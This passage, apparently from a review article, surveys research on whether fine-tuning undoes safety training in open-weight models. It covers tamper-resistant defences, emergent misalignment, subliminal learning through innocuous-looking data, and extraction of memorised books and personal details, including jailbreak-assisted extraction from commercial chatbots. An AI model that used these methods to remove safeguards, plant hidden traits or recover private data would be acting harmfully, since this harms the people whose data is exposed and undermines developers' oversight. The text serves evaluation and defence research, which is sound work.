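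For Qwen3-4B, part of the difference came from refusals, since the post-trained version refused 15% of the time and the base version 9%. The rest came from lower-quality answers. At 8 billion weights, the two versions refused at almost the same rate. Ability also explains why small models looked more resistant than large ones, since their refusal rates were similar but their harmful answers were lower in quality. Comparisons after retraining therefore have to separate willingness from ability, as prompt-based comparisons do.

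TamperBench also does not compare ordinary methods such as SFT and DPO on one base model, and the details of Qwen's alignment training are not public. Nguyen and colleagues did control for the base model when they compared SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO. They prompted the models and also examined their internals. Training with reasoning produced a distinct internal mechanism for refusal in all three base models. But no method met all three of their goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers could correct with small edits.

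### Safeguards built to survive retraining

Some alignment methods are designed to resist tampering. One of the best known, TAR (tamper attack resistance), trains a model against simulated retraining attacks so that its safeguards will survive real ones. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, described it as the first method to remain robust in the paper's red-teaming tests.

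Later tests were less favourable. In TamperBench, the published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the gap came from formatting, because 22% of its responses lacked the required answer letter. When a language model graded the content instead, the score rose only to 24%. TAR was not penalised for this loss under the 10% limit, which applies only to losses caused by an attack.

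Che and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Only one of their nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's score on questions about hazardous biology by more than 10 points, but the model often had trouble writing fluently. This kind of resistance is weak evidence about alignment, because a model that can do very little is also hard to misuse.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models. Four left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores to below 10%, and the attacked models still had average harm scores of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

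The researchers also tested a weaker attack, limiting retraining to 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. They tuned the settings of two defences against this attack. Booster, a defence that tries to reduce how much a model learns from each harmful step, then lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered that of the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

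The strong attack pushed every score close to the maximum, much as Unalignment did in 2023, so it hid differences that the weak attack revealed. But someone who saw only the weak attack's result for Qwen3-8B might have thought Booster was almost unbreakable. Together, the results show that Booster can withstand a little retraining on some models but fails under heavier retraining.

### Following the attack from start to finish

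*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run passed three times through 9,000 harmful examples. The researchers measured harm and capability at 21 points along the way, which gives a more detailed curve than testing at two strengths. They also attacked the undefended models the same way.

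All 72 defended models were more harmful after retraining than before, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. Judged by final scores alone, the defences would look equally useless. The curves over the course of retraining also show whether a defence delayed the rise in harm and whether the attacker had to sacrifice utility to cause it.

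The defence VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, shows why it matters to measure both harm and capability. On Zephyr-7B, the defended model's harm score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. This was the only clear success in the study, although the defended model started with a capability score of 0.425, well below the undefended model's 0.664. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, the attack made the defended model more harmful but also much less useful. Its harm score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while its capability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

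Some defences are designed to withstand retraining. In a survey of fifteen, Zloczower and colleagues distinguished between those meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour and those meant to make such learning destroy its general ability. They argue that both kinds protect only against a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small change to the weights or trains for only a few steps. The developer has to settle on a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then train for longer.

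Their study trained for only three passes through the data, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr-7B with more training. Each run also used a single random seed, and seeds can affect the conclusions. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier study of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in which changing the random seed, the training software or the data overturned the original conclusions.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

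Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get the model to stop refusing. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself after pre-training. Che and colleagues tested eight of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using questions about hazardous biology. For every method that preserved the model's utility, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. So few examples could hardly have taught the models that much biology, which suggests that most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

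A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered baseline on relatively harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

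The researchers then retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as existing safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

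Filtering did not help when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the models resisted retraining combined with supplied information.

Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to retrain than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no such knowledge. If they are right, a developer cannot replace refusal training with filtering for every kind of harm.

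O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 training steps a large number in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps probably has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. The researchers think good data may be the greater obstacle, and note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity benchmark they drew on and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to create.

### Suppressing knowledge during pre-training

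In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi asked whether developers could make missing knowledge even harder to add. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

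They mainly measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be retrained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. RMU is an unlearning method, which they applied to the filtered models after pre-training.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
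| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, while RMU's stayed small. This is encouraging for developers of larger models, but the trend is based on four model sizes with one pre-training run each, and the researchers used a milder form of suppression for the largest model. DETER also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

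The resistance was slight in absolute terms. Retraining on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data, overcame DETER in that model, and retraining eventually overcame every method in the study. Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that the results would apply to dangerous knowledge or to much larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi found that retraining on about 100,000 tokens overcame filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study decided that retraining had succeeded. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. The studies also differed in subject, filter and model size, so the ratio of the two figures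 is not meaningful.

### Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard

The amount of training needed to break a safeguard is a better scale for comparing alignment methods than the ASR after one fixed attack. Testers first choose a level of harm, h, and a limit on lost utility, such as 10%. The effort is then:

effort = the smallest n for which harm(n) ≥ h and utility(n) ≥ 0.9 × utility(0)

Here n is the amount of retraining, in steps, tokens or money. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to half the test questions after 20 steps and model B does so after 400, and both reach 90% after 1,000 steps. A test after 1,000 steps would find no difference between them. A test after 100 steps might find that A had failed and B had not, but it wouldn't show how close B was to failing. The effort scale shows that B took 20 times as many steps as A to reach harmful answers on half the questions.

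This scale has no maximum, so it can distinguish between two methods that both eventually fail. Developers can also compare the result with the effort an attacker could manage. If a safeguard survives the whole test, testers can report its effort as "more than 10,000 steps" instead of calling it unbreakable. They should also run the same attack on an undefended model, because a safeguard that takes 400 steps to break adds little protection if the undefended model takes 350.

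The scale works only if testers look for the easiest way to break the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple attacks with no fine-tuning raised attack success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A model that takes thousands of retraining steps to break may still be easy to misuse in another way.

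Testers who retrain two models at the same learning rate could also mistake a difference in the scale of the weights for a difference in safety. In the two-weight example, one model reacted about 50 times as strongly as the other to the same update, but a learning rate 50 times higher would give the less sensitive model roughly the same reaction. Glarou and Jaggi dealt with this by choosing, for each model, the learning rate and schedule that reached the threshold with the fewest tokens.

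A search over learning rates may not be enough, because different parts of a large network can have different scales. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) re-examines the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by changing how its weights represent its behaviour, which took little compute. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this is taken into account.

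A model can be slow to retrain because it has a lot to learn or because its weights are arranged in a way that slows learning, so effort alone does not prove that knowledge is missing. An attacker who found a way to reverse that arrangement could retrain the model with less effort. Effort therefore measures how well a safeguard holds up against the attacks that testers tried, and claims about what a model knows need other evidence as well.

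### Are these tests relevant to closed models?

Most users of commercial chatbots never have access to the weights. If attackers can only type prompts, it may not be obvious why it matters how many steps of retraining would undo a chatbot's alignment.

However, closed weights can leak or change. Some developers sell fine-tuning services, and developers also update their own models. The results of Bakman and colleagues apply directly to these updates, since a model that passed every prompt-based test may behave differently after further training. A developer can repeat the safety tests after each update, but customers who fine-tune a model may not.

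Weight-based tests may also help predict how well future prompt-based attacks will work. Che and colleagues studied this with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt-based attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65. Developers can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously how badly a model might behave under an unfamiliar prompt.

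A cautious estimate may still rank models incorrectly. If fine-tuning breaks two models completely, the test overestimates the risk from prompts for both and gives no evidence about which is safer. Tampering tests can rank models by this risk only if their results correlate with those of prompt-based tests. Che and colleagues found such a correlation for retraining on harmless text and for pruning, which removes some of the weights, though it was weaker with the secret attack. Adding weight-based and other tampering tests to a statistical model also raised the correlation between its predictions and the worst prompt-based result from 0.77 to 0.83.

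Nearly all of these 65 models were successive versions from eight training runs on the same original model, so they were not independent cases. The researchers also tested nine models with different kinds of refusal training, which are closer to ordinary chatbots. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more than prompting, but with so few models they found no reliable correlation between the success of the two in their main comparison. A developer choosing between two refusal-training methods for a closed chatbot therefore still needs prompt-based tests, even if one method is clearly harder to undo by retraining.

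## Must an exposed harm have come from the training data?

When a chatbot gives a racist answer or explains how to make an illegal drug, it is tempting to conclude that something similar was in its training data. This inference assumes that the response was really harmful, that the test did not supply its content, and that the model could have produced it only by learning from material of that kind. Each assumption can fail, because a harmful-looking answer can arise in at least four ways:

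- The model repeats text from its training data, or something very close to it.
- The model composes the answer from harmless things it has learned.
- The test itself taught the model the behaviour.
- The question or the judge made a harmless or empty answer count as harmful.

The conclusion about the data follows only in the first case.

### Answers that only look harmful

Before tracing a harm to the training data, testers should check that the harm occurred. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack in *What Counts as Attack Success?* A human annotator counted 48 of the responses as harmful. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not counted as harmful. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The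 filter scores only the response, so a refusal that mentions bombs can trigger it. An investigator who took these flags as signs of weapons manuals in Llama 3's training data would be mistaking refusals for harmful responses.

Judges can also rate a response as harmful when it only promises harmful content. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested responses that offered a step-by-step guide but stopped before providing it. One judge had explicit instructions to treat such responses as harmless, but still gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

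A correct harmfulness label may not show whether the harm came from the training data. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its code would not run or its instructions would fail. That makes sense for measuring willingness. But a model can invent a useless recipe without having read a real one, so anyone drawing conclusions about training data also needs to know whether the answer was right. When Bhardwaj and Poria defined the attack success rate (ASR), they assumed that the tested model's answers would not be hallucinated.

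The question can create the apparent harm too, as it may have done when the Unalignment study asked models to choose between politicians.

### Harmful answers from harmless knowledge

The aspirin example from the Unalignment paper is a good argument against inferring from a model's harmful answers that its training data was harmful. Bhardwaj and Poria used it to show that removing a model's ability to answer questions about illegal drugs could damage its knowledge of ordinary medicines. But if a model can work out the dangerous answer from ordinary chemistry, we also can't conclude from that answer that the training data contained a drug recipe.

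Models can combine information from several documents to infer a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris without first writing out any reasoning. It had presumably learned where Paris is during pre-training, and only had to connect that knowledge to the distances.

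Working out a long and exact procedure is much harder. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, for example, could not make up for most of the missing biology. Composition therefore explains a general answer better than it explains one full of precise, correct details that are hard to deduce.

### Behaviour that the test taught

Weight-based tests train the model before questioning it, so the training can easily create the behaviour the test is meant to uncover. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that even narrow training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

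*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), extended the experiment to bad advice. The researchers generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked a copy trained on bad advice about cars for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

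For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of either subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, or good advice as a matched control. They asked each model eight general questions, 30 times each. The table shows the range of misaligned-answer rates across the three subjects.

| Model | After good advice | After harmful advice |
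|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–0.42% | 22.92–27.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–0.42% | 20.74–26.67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.42% | 16.67–27.50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.42–35.00% |

Eight questions is a small sample, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of 26.8% to 34.5% for three fine-tuned models on 168 prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on bad advice only strips away safety training and reveals a malicious tendency that was already there. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so losing it could not explain any change. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow failings, but it was not broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

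The leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from pre-training text, and that training on bad advice makes a malicious one more prominent. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas strengthening randomly chosen features almost never did.

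On this account, pre-training data does contribute to the misbehaviour, but in a way that tells an investigator very little. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features. They found fictional villains, accounts of abuse, sarcasm and opinionated political blogs, which any large collection of web text is likely to contain. (The models' own training data is not public, so the researchers used an open collection as a stand-in.)

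They then fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found, lightly edited and paired with suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote on the same themes, up to 10.42% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.96% for pairs based on random documents under the same settings. The themes therefore mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style. Finding text that matches a model's bad behaviour does not show that the text caused it.

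### How far does this undermine the 2023 results?

Some emergent misalignment may be a side effect of any unusual fine-tuning. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. When they rescored one set of responses with different judges and scoring thresholds, the measured rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) used answers that people had posted to chemistry questions online for fine-tuning. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but both caused some. These findings make small differences hard to interpret, but they do not explain the large gap that Vetter and colleagues found between good and harmful advice.

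Emergent misalignment casts more doubt on the Unalignment study's bias results than on its harmful answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on risky financial advice made it answer harmless questions badly but had little effect on its responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The Unalignment examples, by contrast, directly taught models to comply with harmful requests, so it is unsurprising that they complied.

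Bhardwaj and Poria argue that any bias must have been in the models already because none of the training was meant to teach it. Emergent misalignment also undermines this argument, because training on one subject can change a model's answers on another.

The size of the effect depends on what else is in the training set. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, at 18%. Three of the seven Unalignment chatbots were also trained on ordinary conversations, so the probe may have biased some models more than others.

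### Data that look clean

Finding nothing suspicious in a dataset also doesn't show that a model trained on it will be fine. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to owls, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on what was left. The student developed a preference for owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

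Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write similar numbers acquires a similar shift and, with it, the preference. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, hardly acquired the shift. When the researchers undid the shift in trained students, more than half of the related behaviour disappeared.

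The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested thousands of students under different conditions and counted those that became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The table shows results for small Pythia models, except for the last row, which pairs Pythia with OLMo.

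| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has far more such students than chance would produce. A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, although earlier experiments had suggested it was. Without one, the effect is usually small.

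Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depended on how many weights LoRA added, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

Nief and colleagues also found that a test can easily miss the trait if its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, differs from the one used in training. They trained students under a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When they tested one group with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. When they used the usual prompt for Qwen, the model they were actually using, only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training.

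Later training can also hide the effects of earlier data. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Their test no longer revealed that the model had been trained on insecure code, so passing such a test does not prove that the training data was harmless.

Subliminal learning is not limited to numbers or animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on data unrelated to that task. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, passed on traits without generating any new text. They took an existing preference dataset and kept only the pairs with the highest scores on this formula:

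score = [log p(better | s) − log p(worse | s)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

Here p is the probability that a teacher model gives an answer to the question in the pair, and s is an instruction such as "respond in Spanish". A positive score means that the instruction shifts the teacher slightly towards the better answer. The shift from any one pair is tiny, but the effects of many pairs add up. Students trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method worked across model families.

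Nobody could find the Spanish by reading the pairs one at a time. A more promising approach is to search for an instruction that would explain the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used this search to detect flattery and misalignment in preference data selected by the same formula. On randomly selected pairs, the search almost always returned generic instructions.

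### How much evidence is one answer?

A harmful answer is strong evidence about training data only if models with clean data would rarely give it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let C mean that the data contained the suspect material, and O that testers saw the output in question:

P(C | O) = P(O | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(O | C) × P(C) + P(O | not C) × P(not C)]

The figures in the next table are invented. In both columns, an investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the data was contaminated.

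| | Common output | Rare output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contaminated models that give it | 90% | 20% |
| Share of clean models that give it | 60% | 0.01% |
| Probability of contamination if testers see it | 39% | 99.9% |
| Probability of contamination if they do not | 10% | 26% |

For the common output, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7), or 0.27 ÷ 0.69. Nine in ten contaminated models give the output, but so do six in ten clean ones, so seeing it raises the probability of contamination only from 30% to 39%. A stereotyped answer to a forced-choice question may be similarly weak evidence. The rare output might be a long private letter, reproduced word for word. Most contaminated models would not produce it, so its absence is only weak evidence that a model is clean, but its appearance makes contamination almost certain.

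How strongly a misaligned answer suggests harmful training data depends on what counts as a clean model. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a Llama-3.1-8B model was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, and the model then gives one misaligned answer. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, 22.92% of this model's answers were misaligned after harmful medical advice and 0.42% after good medical advice. The probability therefore rises to 96% if the alternative is good medical advice. If the alternative is odd but harmless data like the aesthetic preferences, with a rate of 5.88%, it rises only to 63%. The 63% is rough because the two studies scored answers differently. The 96% is also uncertain, since the 0.42% rate represents a single answer out of 240.

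### Controls that would test the inference

Investigators rarely know how often a model would produce an output if it had not been trained on the suspect material. The most direct control is to train a reference model in the same way but without that material, then give it the same test. O'Brien and colleagues did this when they retrained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same biology papers. If the reference model gives the harmful answer just as often, the answer is not evidence of contamination. This control is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot run it because they lack the data and computing power.

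An easier option is to run the same test on the base model, before it has learned from instruction or preference data. If the base model gives the same biased answers, those later stages were not needed to produce them. The answers could still come from pre-training or from the test itself. Base models are less reliable at answering questions, so testers should compare the models by the share of valid answers that are biased.

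To find out what the test adds, investigators can fine-tune another copy of the model on the same amount of harmless data, matched as closely as possible to the harmful data in every other way. In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid effect largely disappeared.

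The Unalignment study had no harmless control. The answers in such a control should therefore have been as long and detailed as the harmful ones. Vicuna-1-7B should have written both sets, because subliminal learning could pass on the model's traits from either.

Finally, investigators can remove the examples they suspect, retrain the model and repeat the test. The removal has to be thorough. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model retrained after removing only exact copies of memorised passages could still complete about 40% of them, compared with about 1% after a stricter filter. If the harm persists, its source may be examples that seemed harmless. If it disappears, investigators should also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, to check that the harm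 did not disappear just because there was less training data.

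## Can red teaming show that private text was in the training data?

A long, unusual passage reproduced word for word is the strongest evidence that red teaming can provide about a model's training data.

The probability of producing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of 90%. It would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50), and 100 tokens about 0.003% of the time. Real prose is usually much harder to predict. At 50% for each token, the chance of getting 50 in a row is about one in a quadrillion. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

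Three terms are useful here:

- Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a particular piece of training text, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability.
- Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorised text in its output.
- Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

Red teamers can extract a text from a model only if the model has memorised it, and a model can memorise only text that was in its training data. Failing to extract a text does not show that it was absent from the data, because the model may not have memorised it or the red teamers may not have found a way to extract it.

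### The first extraction experiments

For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 text samples with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They looked for samples that GPT-2 predicted unusually well, usually compared with a second measure such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. They chose 1,800 of these and searched the web for exact matches. GPT-2's creators also checked them against the training data, which OpenAI had not released.

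The researchers identified 604 different memorised passages. Most were ordinary public text such as news, software licences and error logs, but 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The most convincing finds were random strings of letters and digits, which GPT-2 could not have reproduced through its general ability to predict English. One was 87 characters long and appeared in only one training document, ten times.

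Perez and colleagues could search their chatbot's training data. Among its replies to half a million questions, they found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from a training document. That is a much shorter match than 37 words, and 106 of those replies answered questions that asked for a quotation. But 821 of the repeated sequences appeared only once in the pre-training data, so a chatbot can repeat text that isn't famous.

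*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) recovered training text from an aligned chat model, which shows that alignment can hide memorised text without removing it.

### Extracting whole books

Much recent work uses books, partly because authors are suing AI companies over copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

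Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. But it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, and the researchers could regenerate the *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word from its first few words. They could not extract even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, another novel in the collection, from any model.

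In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They also found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. Success with a famous novel therefore doesn't tell us much about whether the same method would recover a private letter that appeared in the data once.

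*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a few words from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models continued the book only after a Best-of-N attack. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

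| Model | Attack needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures are not a ranking of how much each model had memorised. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

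Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the training data, so their claim that it included these passages is based on the length of the matches. As a control, they used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening. This result supports the method only modestly, because all four also failed on one of the older books, *The Duchess War*.

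Weight-based tests can bring out more memorised text, but they need the same care about length. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models on some books and tested them on others. Given a plot summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced long passages of the original book, while the ordinary version told the story in different words.

The paper's best-known result is that a fine-tuned model can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five consecutive words. The researchers collected 100 responses for each excerpt, so they searched for these matches in roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. Their prompts included detailed summaries, about half as long as the excerpts, which may have revealed some of the wording. They also did not test any books from outside the training data. Cooper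 does accept that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

### Invented personal details

Names, phone numbers and addresses are much shorter than 37 words, and models often make them up. Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot 100,000 questions about each of several kinds of personal detail, then checked its answers against the training data.

| Kind of detail | Different ones produced | Found in the training data |
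|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 2,790 | 479 (17%) |
| Email addresses | 5,696 | 749 (13%) |
| US Social Security numbers | 825 | 32 (4%) |

A tester who assumed that every phone number came from the training data would have been wrong about five times out of six. Many of the numbers that did match the training data were not private. Around 200 of the phone numbers belonged to helplines and other services, and 31 of the 32 Social Security numbers looked obviously fake. But 72 of the phone numbers appeared exactly once in the training data, and some of these were real mobile numbers.

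Some matches may also be lucky guesses. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) estimates how many, using three open models. Between 20.8% and 40.7% of the new phone numbers they produced were real entries in the training data. Copying the first six digits of each number and guessing the last four at random would have produced a match only 4.1% to 6.9% of the time. Guessing could therefore account for at most about a fifth of the matches, so the models had memorised some numbers. But most of the numbers were invented, and a tester without the training data could not tell which.

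A model may guess a private detail from clues in the prompt. If the prompt includes a person's full name and their employer's web address, for example, the model may work out their email address from the usual pattern. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined reported leaks in 32 languages while controlling for such clues, and concluded that the clues explained the leaks better than memorisation did. Testers should therefore record everything in the prompt that resembles the detail they are looking for.

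A model can combine real details from its training data into a false statement. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 generated a news article blaming a real murder on a victim of an unrelated shooting. The murder and the shooting victim both appeared in the training data, but no training document connected them.

### Text with more than one source

When a model reproduces a passage from a document, it often could have learned the passage from another source, so the reproduction alone doesn't show that the developer used that document. Cooper and colleagues ran their book test on Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and still extracted four short stretches of one such book. These included quotations from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear on many websites.

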